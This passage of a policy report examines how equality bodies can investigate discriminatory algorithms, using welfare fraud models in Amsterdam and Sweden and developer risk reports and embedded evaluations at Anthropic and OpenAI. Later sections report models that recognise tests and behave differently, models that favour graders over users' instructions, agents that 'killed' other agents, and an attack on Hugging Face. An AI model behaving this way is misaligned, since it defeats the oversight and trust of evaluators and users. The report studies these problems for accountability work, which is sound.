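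A body with a few hundred records can confirm a severe disparity but will often miss a moderate one. It should also be wary when an organisation reports "no significant difference" from a small sample, because a test of 200 men and 200 women would usually find no significant difference even if the true rates were 20% and 16%.

Paired tests can work with fewer cases because they remove most of the differences between applicants. Suppose a tester submits 500 CVs twice, once with a career break and once without, and the software shortlists 100 of the versions without a break and 80 of those with one. The rates are again 20% and 16%. If these were 1,000 unrelated applicants, the gap could easily be luck. But in a paired test, only the pairs with different results matter. If only the version without the break was shortlisted in 30 pairs, and only the version with it in 10, luck alone would produce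 such an uneven split only about once in 450 tests.

### A well-documented system in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, scored new welfare applications and sent the suspicious ones to an investigator. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (June 2025), the city released its code and documentation as soon as the journalists asked. The model used only 15 inputs, none of which recorded sex, ethnic background or similar characteristics. The designers knew some inputs might still act as proxies for these characteristics, so they built an extensive set of fairness tests.

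The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results for the first version depended heavily on the choice of measure.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
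| Share flagged among applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the fourth. The city chose to equalise the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. If one group has more applications with real problems, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise all four measures at once.

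To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality whose cases had merited an investigation and to applicants with a non-Western nationality whose cases had not, and less weight to the rest. The model therefore learned a weaker link between a non-Western nationality and suspicion. Applicants with a non-Western nationality had been almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western nationality, and after the change the two groups were almost equal.

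From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations than the old manual process but was not noticeably better at finding applications that merited investigation. In November 2023, the city announced that it was abandoning the project.

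Nobody has fully explained the reversal, though chance may account for part of the new bias. Distinguishing error rates of, say, 17% and 14%, about the gap found between women and men, takes nearly 2,300 people in each group, and a three-month pilot in one city may not supply that many. More than half the cases in the training data had merited an investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people, so the city probably set the threshold too low, which would explain the excess of investigations.

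An equality body reading the file in May 2023 would have had little reason to object to the treatment of migrants. It would have found a simple model, a reasoned choice of fairness measure, and results from before and after the correction. A careful reader could still have noticed that the city had corrected only for nationality, which widened the gap between parents and other applicants. The file could not have included the bias in the pilot, because that bias had not yet occurred.

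The city found the new bias because it kept comparing groups after the launch. Once the documentation duties begin, Article 77 bodies that receive a file with good pre-launch results will therefore have reason to ask for the first few months of live results before closing the case.

A body without data scientists can also use the journalists' method. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned only totals. For each group, the totals give four numbers: how many people the model rightly flagged, wrongly flagged, rightly passed over and wrongly passed over. A caseworker can ask for those four numbers and calculate every row of the table above from them. But the caseworker has to trust the organisation's counting. Amsterdam could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures, although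 Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation and the conclusions stayed the same.

### Outcome data in Sweden

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, was far less open. Since 2013 it had used machine learning to choose which parents claiming a benefit for staying home with a sick child to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes three years of freedom-of-information requests, nearly all of which the agency refused. It argued that disclosure would help fraudsters, and at one point called figures from its own annual reports confidential.

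Official reviewers had raised concerns long before. In 2016, a government committee on privacy called the practice "citizen profiling". In 2020, the agency's own data protection officer questioned whether the system was legal. The most important review came from ISF, the inspectorate that supervises the agency. ISF obtained records of people the system had selected, and concluded in 2018 that the system did not treat applicants equally. The agency rejected this conclusion, questioned the analysis and went on using the system.

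Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet later obtained the inspectorate's dataset, which included the demographic characteristics of more than 6,000 people the system had flagged in 2017. The journalists did not have the model. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodologies Archive* describes how they tested the outcomes against six definitions of fairness and had eight outside experts review parts of the work. In November 2024, they reported that the system disproportionately selected women, migrants, people on low incomes and people without a university education. Members of these groups who had done nothing wrong were also more likely than others to come under suspicion. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the system was largely ineffective at finding men and rich people who had cheated.

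This is strong evidence about 2017 but weaker evidence about 2024, because the agency may have changed the model in between and would not disclose anything that could settle whether it had. Outcome data also cannot show which inputs caused the disparities, whereas the altered copies in Rotterdam did.

But Sweden had both the evidence and the technical skill. A public inspectorate had reached a similar conclusion from the same data six years earlier, though it could not make the agency act on it.

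### How Sweden's watchdogs responded

Sweden's Equality Ombudsman (DO) had the legal power to intervene, because the Social Insurance Agency is one of the few government agencies whose decisions Swedish law lets it supervise for discrimination. Yet *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), a report by Sweden's national audit office (Riksrevisionen), found that the Ombudsman's supervision had not clearly pushed agencies to do more against ethnic discrimination in their decisions. Since 2021, the Ombudsman has mainly investigated individual complaints. No complaint about ethnic discrimination in such decisions had led to consequences for any of the seven agencies the auditors examined, including the Social Insurance Agency.

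The Ombudsman focused on complaints because critics had said it investigated too few of them. It opened 582 investigations in 2022, up from 64 in 2020. This probably served many victims better, but relying on complaints is a poor way to find a biased algorithm, because the parents the system flagged did not know it existed. The Ombudsman understood the general problem and ran projects on the risks of AI in public agencies, but Riksrevisionen saw no clear effect on the agencies. Riksrevisionen recommended that the Ombudsman consider opening investigations on its own initiative, even without an identified victim.

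The data protection authority, IMY, did open a case. Its letter of 19 June, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), cited the journalists' article as one reason and asked the agency six sets of questions, most of which a lawyer could have written. IMY asked whether the agency used AI to select people, what personal data this involved and how many people it affected. It also requested the agency's data protection impact assessment and planned to ask more precise questions later.

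It never sent them. The agency replied on 5 September that it had used a machine-learning risk profile but had withdrawn it just over a month earlier. IMY closed the case on 18 November because the processing it had meant to examine had stopped (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). It did not rule on whether the system had been legal.

IMY's letter may thus have led the agency to stop using the system, which the inspectorate's statistics had not done. The agency gave Computer Weekly a different reason. It said it had stopped to assess whether the system complied with the AI Act, and that new data from employers on absences would now serve much of the same purpose. The timing suggests that the letter played a part, but doesn't prove it.

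Closing the case saved IMY's resources for systems still in use, which is a reasonable priority, but it left the parents whom the system had flagged since 2013 without a finding they could use to seek compensation. IMY had some technical expertise, since an IT security specialist took part in the final decision, and it had the legal power to demand answers, but it chose not to continue.

### Do auditors need to see inside?

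Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that an auditor who can only query a system cannot audit it rigorously. Nobody can try every input, so the auditor has to generalise from a small sample and may miss rare failures. The auditor also cannot study the system's parts separately. Explanations that outsiders infer from outputs are often unreliable, and finding a failure through queries shows little about its cause or how to repair it.

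An auditor with white-box access can use the model's parameters to search for failures systematically instead of guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model slightly to see what abilities or biases appear. The code, training data and documentation help the auditor decide where to look.

Companies object that this would expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could work on the company's premises or through a secure remote connection, under legal duties of confidentiality. Amsterdam ran the outsiders' tests on its own computers, which shows that a version of this can work for a public body.

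A more important objection is that equality bodies may not need a rigorous audit in this sense, because indirect discrimination is largely a question of results. Without seeing inside a system, Global Witness and the journalists in Sweden both produced enough evidence to put serious questions to the organisations they investigated. White-box methods also require specialists, who can disagree about what they see.

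The Rotterdam case supports Casper and colleagues less directly than it appears to. Although the journalists had the model file, their main experiment consisted of feeding it inputs and comparing the scores, as a black-box tester does. The training data held roughly 12,700 people, so scoring at least two altered copies of each person's record for each of 315 inputs means about eight million scores, a scale no outsider could have reached. The journalists' advantage came more from unlimited use of the model, a list of the inputs to change and realistic records to change them in than from studying the model's parameters.

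A later investigation supports the same conclusion. In May 2026, Lighthouse Reports, Africa Uncensored and The Guardian published a test of the system that sets health insurance premiums for millions of Kenyans. The system estimates a household's income from 43 variables, such as whether the roof is made of tiles or iron sheets. The journalists obtained the training data and the variables, rebuilt the model from them, and found that it systematically overcharged the poor and undercharged the rich. A rebuilt model may differ from the original in its details, but those differences are unlikely to explain errors that run in the same direction across whole income groups.

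For systems like these, which turn a table of personal details into a score, a rights-protection body that can get only limited access should probably ask first for the list of inputs, outcomes by group and the ability to run test cases. It can ask for the parameters later if the organisation disputes the cause of a disparity. General-purpose language models are harder to test this way because their inputs are open-ended, so the argument for examining their internals is stronger.

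### Limits of testing

A lack of records on ethnicity hinders many tests. Riksrevisionen found that several Swedish agencies were unsure how to look for ethnic discrimination without breaking data protection rules. Most had not investigated what those rules allowed. The auditors suggested that, where the law permits, agencies group people by their own and their parents' country of birth, with countries combined into large regions.

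A study of the Swedish police compared how often police and prosecutors dropped suspected drug offences because no crime had occurred. They dropped about 30% for this reason when the suspect's mother was born in Africa or south-west Asia, and about 15% when she was born in a Nordic country. This suggests that the police act on weaker grounds against the first group. An equality body could apply the same test to a fraud model without access to the model, because the comparison needs only the results of the checks.

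Paired tests avoid the problem of missing records because the tester decides what each application contains. However, the tester can create applicants with combinations of traits that are rare in real people. Some of the altered records in Rotterdam may have described people over 60 with young children, and a model's score for such a person is weak evidence of how it treats real applicants. The artificial dataset gave mostly similar results, so this is less of a concern in the Rotterdam case.

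Test results also go out of date. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and only 70% of the inputs in the 2020–21 version had been in the 2017–18 version. The bias in Amsterdam's model changed between the trial and the pilot. A body that requests a test should ask which version the testers will use and when the organisation last changed the model, and should request a new test after a major change.

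A clear disparity may still be lawful. In February 2024, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tested a model that selects benefit claims for investigation. According to Computer Weekly, the department found "statistically significant" disparities for every protected characteristic it analysed, including age, disability and nationality. Chance is unlikely to explain these disparities, but the department might still be able to justify them.

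Organisations may also dispute that there is any harm. When the Swedish journalists presented their findings, Anders Viseth, who oversaw the agency's fraud algorithm, replied that being investigated was not a disadvantage because a human always made the final decision. Better statistics would not answer this objection, but a lawyer could answer it by pointing out that the agency delayed payments while it investigated and that some parents could not cover basic expenses in the meantime.

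## Can documents reveal harmful behaviour in general-purpose AI models?

The fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam each did one job with a fixed list of inputs. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, accepts almost any text and can draft a letter, write software or rank job applicants. Its developer can publish hundreds of pages about it without having tested the use that someone later complains about.

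Published documents have revealed some harmful behaviour. But the best recent evidence on the documents' accuracy comes from reviews of safety risks, such as models that act against their developers' intentions, rather than reviews of discrimination.

### Why a file on the model covers so little of its behaviour

A hypothetical recruitment agency sorts applications using software it bought from a small firm. The firm sends each CV, along with written instructions, to another company's language model.

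An applicant's result depends partly on those instructions. If the agency asks for people who are "likely to stay for years", the model may mark down women in their early thirties, although it might treat them fairly when asked only about forklift experience. The result also depends on the tools connected to the model. A model that can search the web might find an applicant's age or photograph, which the agency had deliberately left out. The developer may also replace the model with a newer version, so test results from January may not apply to the software in March.

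If the software firm's customers use 10 sets of instructions in 4 languages, with web search on or off, and the model's developer releases 3 versions in a year, there are 240 combinations, and the developer may have tested none of them.

Rare behaviour is hard to rule out even for a single combination. Suppose a tester sends the model 1,000 realistic applications and it never treats a pregnancy as a drawback. If the true rate were 0.3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no cases (0.997^1,000). The test therefore cannot exclude a rate of nearly 0.3% with the usual 95% confidence. At 500,000 applications a year, that rate could affect almost 1,500 people. A developer's statement that "we found no cases" may be true, but a reader needs to know how many tests the developer ran and how closely they resembled real use.

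### Which documents exist, and who can get them

Developers often publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities, test results and safeguards. Some also publish risk reports, which argue that the remaining dangers are acceptable. *Risk Report* (2026), published in August by Claude's developer, Anthropic, assesses whether the company's models have hidden abilities or harmful tendencies, and whether its safeguards would contain the damage. A caseworker can download such reports, but Anthropic has also shown outside evaluators a private version with more information.

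This split between public and private versions may become more common. Partnership on AI warned in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on non-public disclosure.

Article 53 of the AI Act sets separate documentation duties for developers of general-purpose models. It is uncertain whether an equality body could use Article 77 to get this documentation. Article 77 now covers more than high-risk systems, but a market surveillance authority that lacks the documents has to request them from a system's provider or deployer. In the example, these are the small software firm and the agency, which may have only what the model's developer gave them.

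| Document | Author | How an equality body might get it |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Model developer | Download it |
| Risk report | Model developer | Download the public version; for the private one, ask the developer or use any national powers that reach it |
| Article 53 documentation | Model developer | Possibly through Article 77 |
| Technical documentation of the hiring software | Software firm | Article 77, once the duty to keep it applies |
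| Instructions, settings and records of results | Software firm and agency | National powers of inquiry |

For a complaint about hiring, the agency's instructions and records will usually be more useful than the model developer's documents, because they concern how the model was actually used. If a manager pastes CVs into a chatbot, there may be no file on that use, and the equality body would then have to ask for the chat history.

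### What developers leave out

The broadest check on what developers publish is an annual index run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a company could disclose about its main model or its own practices. The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to about 41.

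Part of that fall comes from changes in the index, because the researchers made several indicators stricter and added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without those four, the average would have been about 49. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

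The companies disclosed least about the data and computing power they used to train their models, how people use the models, and what effects this has. An equality body would particularly want the information on use, because it could show whether customers rely on a model to choose employees or tenants. Six companies, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI, scored zero for basic information about their models, such as size and components.

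Developers publish many test results but, according to Wan and colleagues, often say too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a reader cannot tell whether a model had been trained on the answers.

Some documents answer a question too vaguely to be useful. In the system card for its o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI described the training data as "diverse datasets, including information that is publicly available on the internet", plus material from partners, users and human trainers. A lawyer could not tell from this description whether the models had been trained on past hiring decisions. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists the passage under its indicator on how OpenAI acquires data, on which the company scored zero.

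The index measures how much companies disclose, not how fair their models are. IBM scored 95 and Elon Musk's company xAI scored 14, but those scores do not show which company's model treats women better. IBM's score does show that a company can disclose far more than most do. The most open companies sell mainly to other businesses, and perhaps they disclose more because those customers insist on knowing what they are buying.

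### A company that published bad news about itself

A developer's own report can disclose harmful behaviour, as Anthropic's did in August. According to *Anthropic's Risk Report*, a summary on Enterprise DNA's business blog, AI agents had "killed" other agents, which presumably means shutting down their programs, and Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

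In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi describes having been sceptical of risk reports but coming to value them, because Anthropic had revealed alarming information it did not have to disclose. That judgement assumed that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Admitting to some bad behaviour makes a report more credible, but readers cannot tell from this how much has been left out.

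A lawyer can use a developer's admission without understanding how the model works. If a system card said that the model rated identical CVs differently depending on the applicant's name, an employer who then used that model to choose staff would find it hard to claim they didn't know. Finding such an admission is difficult, since Anthropic's report alone runs to 186 pages.

### A public report and its private version

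In the public version of the same report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The speed matters because some researchers fear that AI that helps build stronger AI could outpace human oversight. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, compared Anthropic's public statement with the private version of the report.

According to the consultant Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate of the factor in the private report was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it "plausible" that the true factor was above two. From figures in that report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

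Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it understated how close to 2 the company thought it might be. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

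The dispute was about the speed of AI research, so it is not evidence of whether Anthropic's models discriminate. But it does show that a doubt in an internal document can disappear from the public one. Similarly, in the Robodebt affair, officials turned "unclear" in a draft into a confident explanation for the Ombudsman. Unlike those officials, Anthropic gave the evaluators the document that revealed the discrepancy. An equality body that receives a polished summary can ask for the internal report behind it, and a lawyer can compare the two.

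METR found the discrepancy without running the unreleased models. Over about eleven weeks, it studied test scores and training records and interviewed Anthropic's researchers. According to Brinsa, one of the most useful facts was the date each model became available to most employees. An equality body could ask an employer for similar dates and check whether complaints rose after a new version came into use.

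METR's staff still needed expertise to interpret the records, and even their estimates were imprecise. Most of them concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them about 12 times faster at their work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. An employer's impression that new software has made hiring fairer deserves the same caution.

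### What embedded evaluators can publish

In autumn 2026, outside evaluators began working inside the AI company Anthropic under a new arrangement. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information might help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. The evaluators would see more than the company published and share their evidence and conclusions with the public. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six METR employees had received company equipment and access to internal tools.

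OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The pilots cover OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring, and how well it aligns its models with its intentions. They are not investigations of discrimination either.

Companies have kept different amounts of control over what evaluators publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier and lighter review, relied solely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole text. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto under the newer arrangement. The nonprofit research group Transluce set out its own conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

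| Assessment | What the evaluators can see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's chapter on misalignment, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
| Assessment of the speed of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Private report, internal data and interviews | Could redact any non-public information, and removed much of it |
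| Employee-like access at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal tools and systems | No veto; can require redaction of certain sensitive findings |
| Six-week pilot at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Some models, internal tests and records of past runs | Can request redactions; no publication of results on internal-only models |

The right to redact has already made a large difference. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The reason is plausible, but one of Anthropic's co-founders conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR could at least tell readers where a redaction mattered.

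At OpenAI, critics mainly objected to the limits on evaluators' access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give evaluators "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx pointed out that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

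An equality body is likely to face the same two problems, since an organisation can narrow its access and confidentiality rules can limit what it publishes. Transluce has negotiated a partial remedy, under which it will publicly report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. A board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI will also receive the unredacted findings. An equality body could adopt the first practice in its own reports, because a company could rarely argue that a list of refused requests reveals a trade secret.

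Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month assignment by six Apollo staff, during which Apollo had a similar right to explain the limits of its work. Explaining those limits helps readers judge a reassuring result, because an evaluator who found no problem in three selected tests has shown less than one who could choose from all the tests.

### Would a developer's bias test reveal discrimination in hiring?

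A developer might test its model for bias and still miss discrimination in a particular workplace. In a hypothetical test, the developer gives the model 2,000 pairs of CVs and has it choose one applicant from each pair. The two CVs in each pair list the same qualifications, but one has a man's name and the other a woman's.

| Job | Pairs | Man preferred | Woman preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
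| Care worker | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The model's biases follow the stereotype of each job, like the audiences for Facebook's job advertisements. It picks the man over the woman in 60% of pairs for mechanic jobs, and it favours women for care work. These biases cancel out in the total, so the developer could truthfully report that the model shows no overall preference for either sex.

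A system card would therefore show the discrimination only if it gave results for each job as well as the total. A caseworker could read that table without help. If the card omits these results, the equality body can ask the developer for them, and for the wording of the instructions used in the test.

The full table might not settle a complaint against the recruitment agency from the earlier example. Through its instructions, the software firm could remove the preference for men, for instance by hiding names, or strengthen it by asking for someone who will "fit into an all-male team". Someone would have to run the pairs through the agency's own software, with its current settings and the same version of the model.

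Such a test could be fairly small. Suppose the software is given 200 new pairs for the mechanic's job and favours the man in 120 of them. If it favoured neither sex, a split at least this uneven would occur in fewer than 1 in 150 tests.

The tester should also repeat some of the pairs, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. They should swap the order of the two CVs as well, because if the man's CV always came first, a model that tends to pick the first CV would appear to prefer men.

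### When a model recognises a test

Some AI models can detect that a question probably comes from a test and may then behave differently, much as restaurant staff might clean up when they recognise a hygiene inspector. This can happen without anyone designing the model to do it. Test questions often look artificial, and a model trained on many of them may learn what the people or programs that grade its answers tend to reward.

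Apollo Research reports that its work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. The collaboration also found that models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over the user's instructions as training by rewards progresses. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its August report the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes.

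This affects documents as much as tests. A developer can honestly record a good result that does not hold in ordinary use, and an authority that repeats the test may get the same misleading result. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason outsiders should not examine only the finished model shortly before its release. It argues that a test that late could not have caught the problem behind an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

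An evaluator inside the company may be able to look for signs that a model detected a possible test. Transluce, for example, will have access to the models' unedited written reasoning. An equality body examining an employer's software is unlikely to get this access, and it would need help to interpret thousands of records of that reasoning.

In a discrimination case, a model given two CVs that are identical except for the name might detect the test and rate them equally for that reason. A tester can reduce this risk by varying the wording, submitting the two versions separately and mixing them with ordinary applications.

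The equality body can also compare the test results with the agency's records. Suppose the software shortlists 20% of both men and women in the test, but 20% of men and 12% of women among real applicants. The model may have detected the test, the real applicants may have differed in their qualifications, or the agency may have changed its instructions. The equality body cannot tell which from these figures, but it can ask the agency to explain the lower rate for women, and the test result would not be an adequate answer.

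## What expertise do these bodies have, and what can they borrow?

Most lawyers and caseworkers do not have the skills to design a fair test for a language model or check a professor's statistics. Several rights-protection bodies say they lack these skills, the money to pay for them, or both. They can borrow specialists from other public authorities, universities and campaign groups, and AI tools can now explain much of a technical file to an untrained reader. But someone on the staff still has to recognise when help is needed and judge whether the answers are reliable.

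### Staff, money and workload

France's Defender of Rights had 262 staff in 2025, plus 650 volunteer delegates who met the public in more than 1,000 places. According to the Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026), it received 165,011 complaints and requests for information or referral that year, 17% more than in 2024. The delegates handle over three quarters of its complaints. If they had handled three quarters of everything received, the rest would still have averaged about 157 cases per staff member, including staff who never handle complaints.

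Much of this work is urgent and has little to do with AI. Complaints about the rights of foreign nationals rose from about 6,000 in 2019 to more than 50,000 in 2025. More than three quarters of them concerned the renewal of residence permits, partly because of faults in the government's online platform, and some people lost their jobs or benefits while they waited. An institution with this caseload has good reason to hire another caseworker before a data scientist. It also has little time to look for problems nobody has reported. Only eight of its 268 formal decisions in 2025 were to open a case on its own initiative.

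In its *Submission to the Public Consultation on National Implementation of EU Harmonised Rules* (2024), the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission said it had a "critical mass" of experts on human rights and equality, but no in-house expertise on how AI affects those rights. Since 2014 it had also taken on several new jobs, such as monitoring the UN disability convention and reporting on human trafficking, and it said its budget had not grown to match. The commission was asking for money, so it had a reason to stress the shortage. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission similarly says in its *Strategic Plan 2025–28* that its budget has fallen since 2010 while its duties have expanded.

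According to the national summaries in Xenidis's report, equality bodies in Belgium have limited money, staff and technical resources, and the same shortages may hold back Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman.

In Portugal, limited legal powers are a bigger obstacle than a lack of expertise. The Commission for Citizenship and Gender Equality, one of the country's equality bodies, had no power to investigate or go to court when Xenidis's report appeared in December 2025. Portugal had listed 14 authorities under Article 77 of the AI Act, including the inspectorates for finance and defence, but neither the Ombudsman nor any equality body. The Commission would therefore have had no right under the Act to see an AI system's documentation, even if it had employed a data scientist.

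### What training has covered

Equality bodies in several countries have started by training the staff they already have. Since 2020, the Council of Europe has run courses on AI and discrimination with public institutions in seven countries. France has held them in five years, and Ireland joined in 2026. The courses aim to give people "initial expertise". Participants learn how AI can lead to discrimination, which laws and regulators apply, and how to advise others on preventing it. The courses do not aim to teach participants to analyse data or test a system.

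The EU and the Council of Europe jointly funded a project for equality bodies in Belgium, Finland and Portugal. It ran from 2024 to 2026 and produced legal studies, policy guidelines, training and a method for assessing cases, according to the Council of Europe's *Upholding equality and non-discrimination by Equality bodies*.

The Belgian course had eight modules, three of them on Belgian law and cases. About 100 people from public authorities, regulators and equality bodies attended its opening seminar in October 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *Public authorities getting equipped with AI knowledge and non-discrimination tools in Belgium* (2025). This mix is useful because the AI Act relies on market surveillance authorities to recognise a possible rights problem and pass it on. Teaching a product inspector to recognise indirect discrimination might bring an equality body more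 cases than teaching its own lawyers about machine learning.

Finland held two courses, each for a broad group of officials and other interested people. The second began in January 2026 and included two months of online study. The target for the two courses combined was 140 people, according to the Council of Europe's *Building AI literacy and anti-discrimination capacities in Finnish public administration* (2026).

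The assessment method is the part of the project closest to everyday casework. It guides a caseworker step by step through deciding whether a complaint may involve AI, investigating the system and choosing a remedy. According to the Council of Europe's *New tool to tackle algorithmic discrimination* (2026), equality bodies and other experts tried out a draft in Brussels in April 2026. The final version is now available in six languages.

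These figures cover attendance and targets, not results. One of the project's stated aims was to increase equality bodies' "readiness to uncover discrimination", which is hard to measure. An equality body could test the effect of a course more directly by giving staff 20 old complaints, six of which turned out to involve an algorithm. It could count how many of the six they spot before and after the course, and how many false alarms they raise. A year later, it could check whether staff were asking more organisations about their software.

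Even well-trained staff need a complaints system that helps them identify AI cases. Shrishak and Pénicaud report that the Belgian equality body Unia has a field for recording whether a case involves AI, but it is so far into the form that people easily overlook it. Staff are also so busy that they may not notice when several people complain about the same organisation. Moving the field to the first page would take little work and might reveal more cases than further training would.

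Equinet, the equality bodies' network, also offers training based on cases. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Equality* describes a 2022 "legal clinic" in which members worked through two lawsuits, and a 2023 visit to the Defender of Rights to study how data protection law can help in discrimination cases. A working group of experts from different equality bodies has also met every year since 2022. A lawyer with a difficult case may get more help from a colleague abroad who has already handled a similar one than from a general course.

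### Who can lend expertise

An equality body or ombudsman can get technical help from many places, but the helper often has a different question in mind.

| Source of expertise | Example | Who usually sets the question | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own specialists | The Dutch Institute's research team in the childcare benefits affair | The body itself | Permanent cost; knowledge may leave with one person |
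| Shared government team | France's PEReN | The body, if the team has time | Competing requests; ties to the government |
| Market surveillance authority | Tests under Article 77 | The authority, with the body's involvement | No fixed deadline |
| Data protection authority | France's CNIL | The authority | Interested mainly in personal data |
| Audit office | France's Cour des comptes | The audit office, sometimes at the body's request | Has its own priorities |
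| Statistics office | Dutch figures on the origin of benefits victims | Whoever requests the figures | Can count outcomes but not explain them |
| University or non-profit auditor | Professors who advised equality bodies on AI cases | The funder or client | May work for the other side |
| Campaign group | Global Witness's advertisements on Facebook | The group | Already has a position |

**Shared teams.** France's economy ministry hosts PEReN, a team of about 20 data scientists that serves all central agencies and regulators. If 40 organisations shared the team equally, each would get half of one person's time. But an equality body might need three people for two months and then nobody for a year, and a shared team can meet that need more easily than a permanent post can. The arrangement becomes awkward if a complaint concerns software that the economy ministry uses. Shrishak and Pénicaud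 therefore want clear rules on cooperation and safeguards for the equality body's independence.

Market surveillance authorities may become the most important source of help once the rules on high-risk systems apply and Article 77 bodies can ask them for tests. Shrishak and Pénicaud advise equality bodies to agree on the practical details before a case arises, including who will run a test, what it will cover, how long it should take and what "close involvement" means. If the authority hires an outside company to run the test, the equality body would want to know whether that company also works for the system's provider.

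Equality bodies can offer their knowledge of discrimination in return. According to the Finnish summary in Xenidis's report, every authority supervising AI needs to know how to identify discrimination. A product inspector may know how to run 10,000 applications through recruitment software but not know that a lower score after maternity leave raises a different legal question from a lower score after a year of travel.

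Some equality bodies work with their national data protection authority. Cooperation is unusually close in France, where the Defender of Rights is a member of the board of the CNIL, the data protection authority, and hears about every case the CNIL receives. In Norway, the equality body has worked with the data protection authority in a "regulatory sandbox", where organisations develop AI systems under official guidance. In Britain, the two authorities worked together on test cases in recruitment, finance, healthcare and higher education.

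A data protection authority can examine an algorithm thoroughly without checking whether it discriminates. Belgium's authority has ruled on a car-sharing company's credit scores and on a model built from payment card data. According to Xenidis, both decisions concerned privacy law requirements with no direct bearing on discrimination. An equality body would have to investigate separately whether the credit scores disadvantage women, ideally while the other authority's specialists still have access to the data.

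Legal limits on sharing information may also be an obstacle. The AI Act provides for market surveillance authorities to share information with Article 77 bodies, but two Article 77 bodies may need a separate legal basis to share it with each other. Without one, an equality body that obtained a provider's file might be unable to show it to the data protection authority's technologists.

**Audit and statistics offices.** In December 2025, France's audit office, the Cour des comptes, published a study of how much teaching time pupils lose in lower secondary school. The Defender of Rights, a rights-protection body, had requested the study and so got experienced analysts at a large public institution to investigate its question, though the question was not about AI. Audit offices also examined algorithms in Rotterdam and hiring audits in New York, but they chose those subjects themselves.

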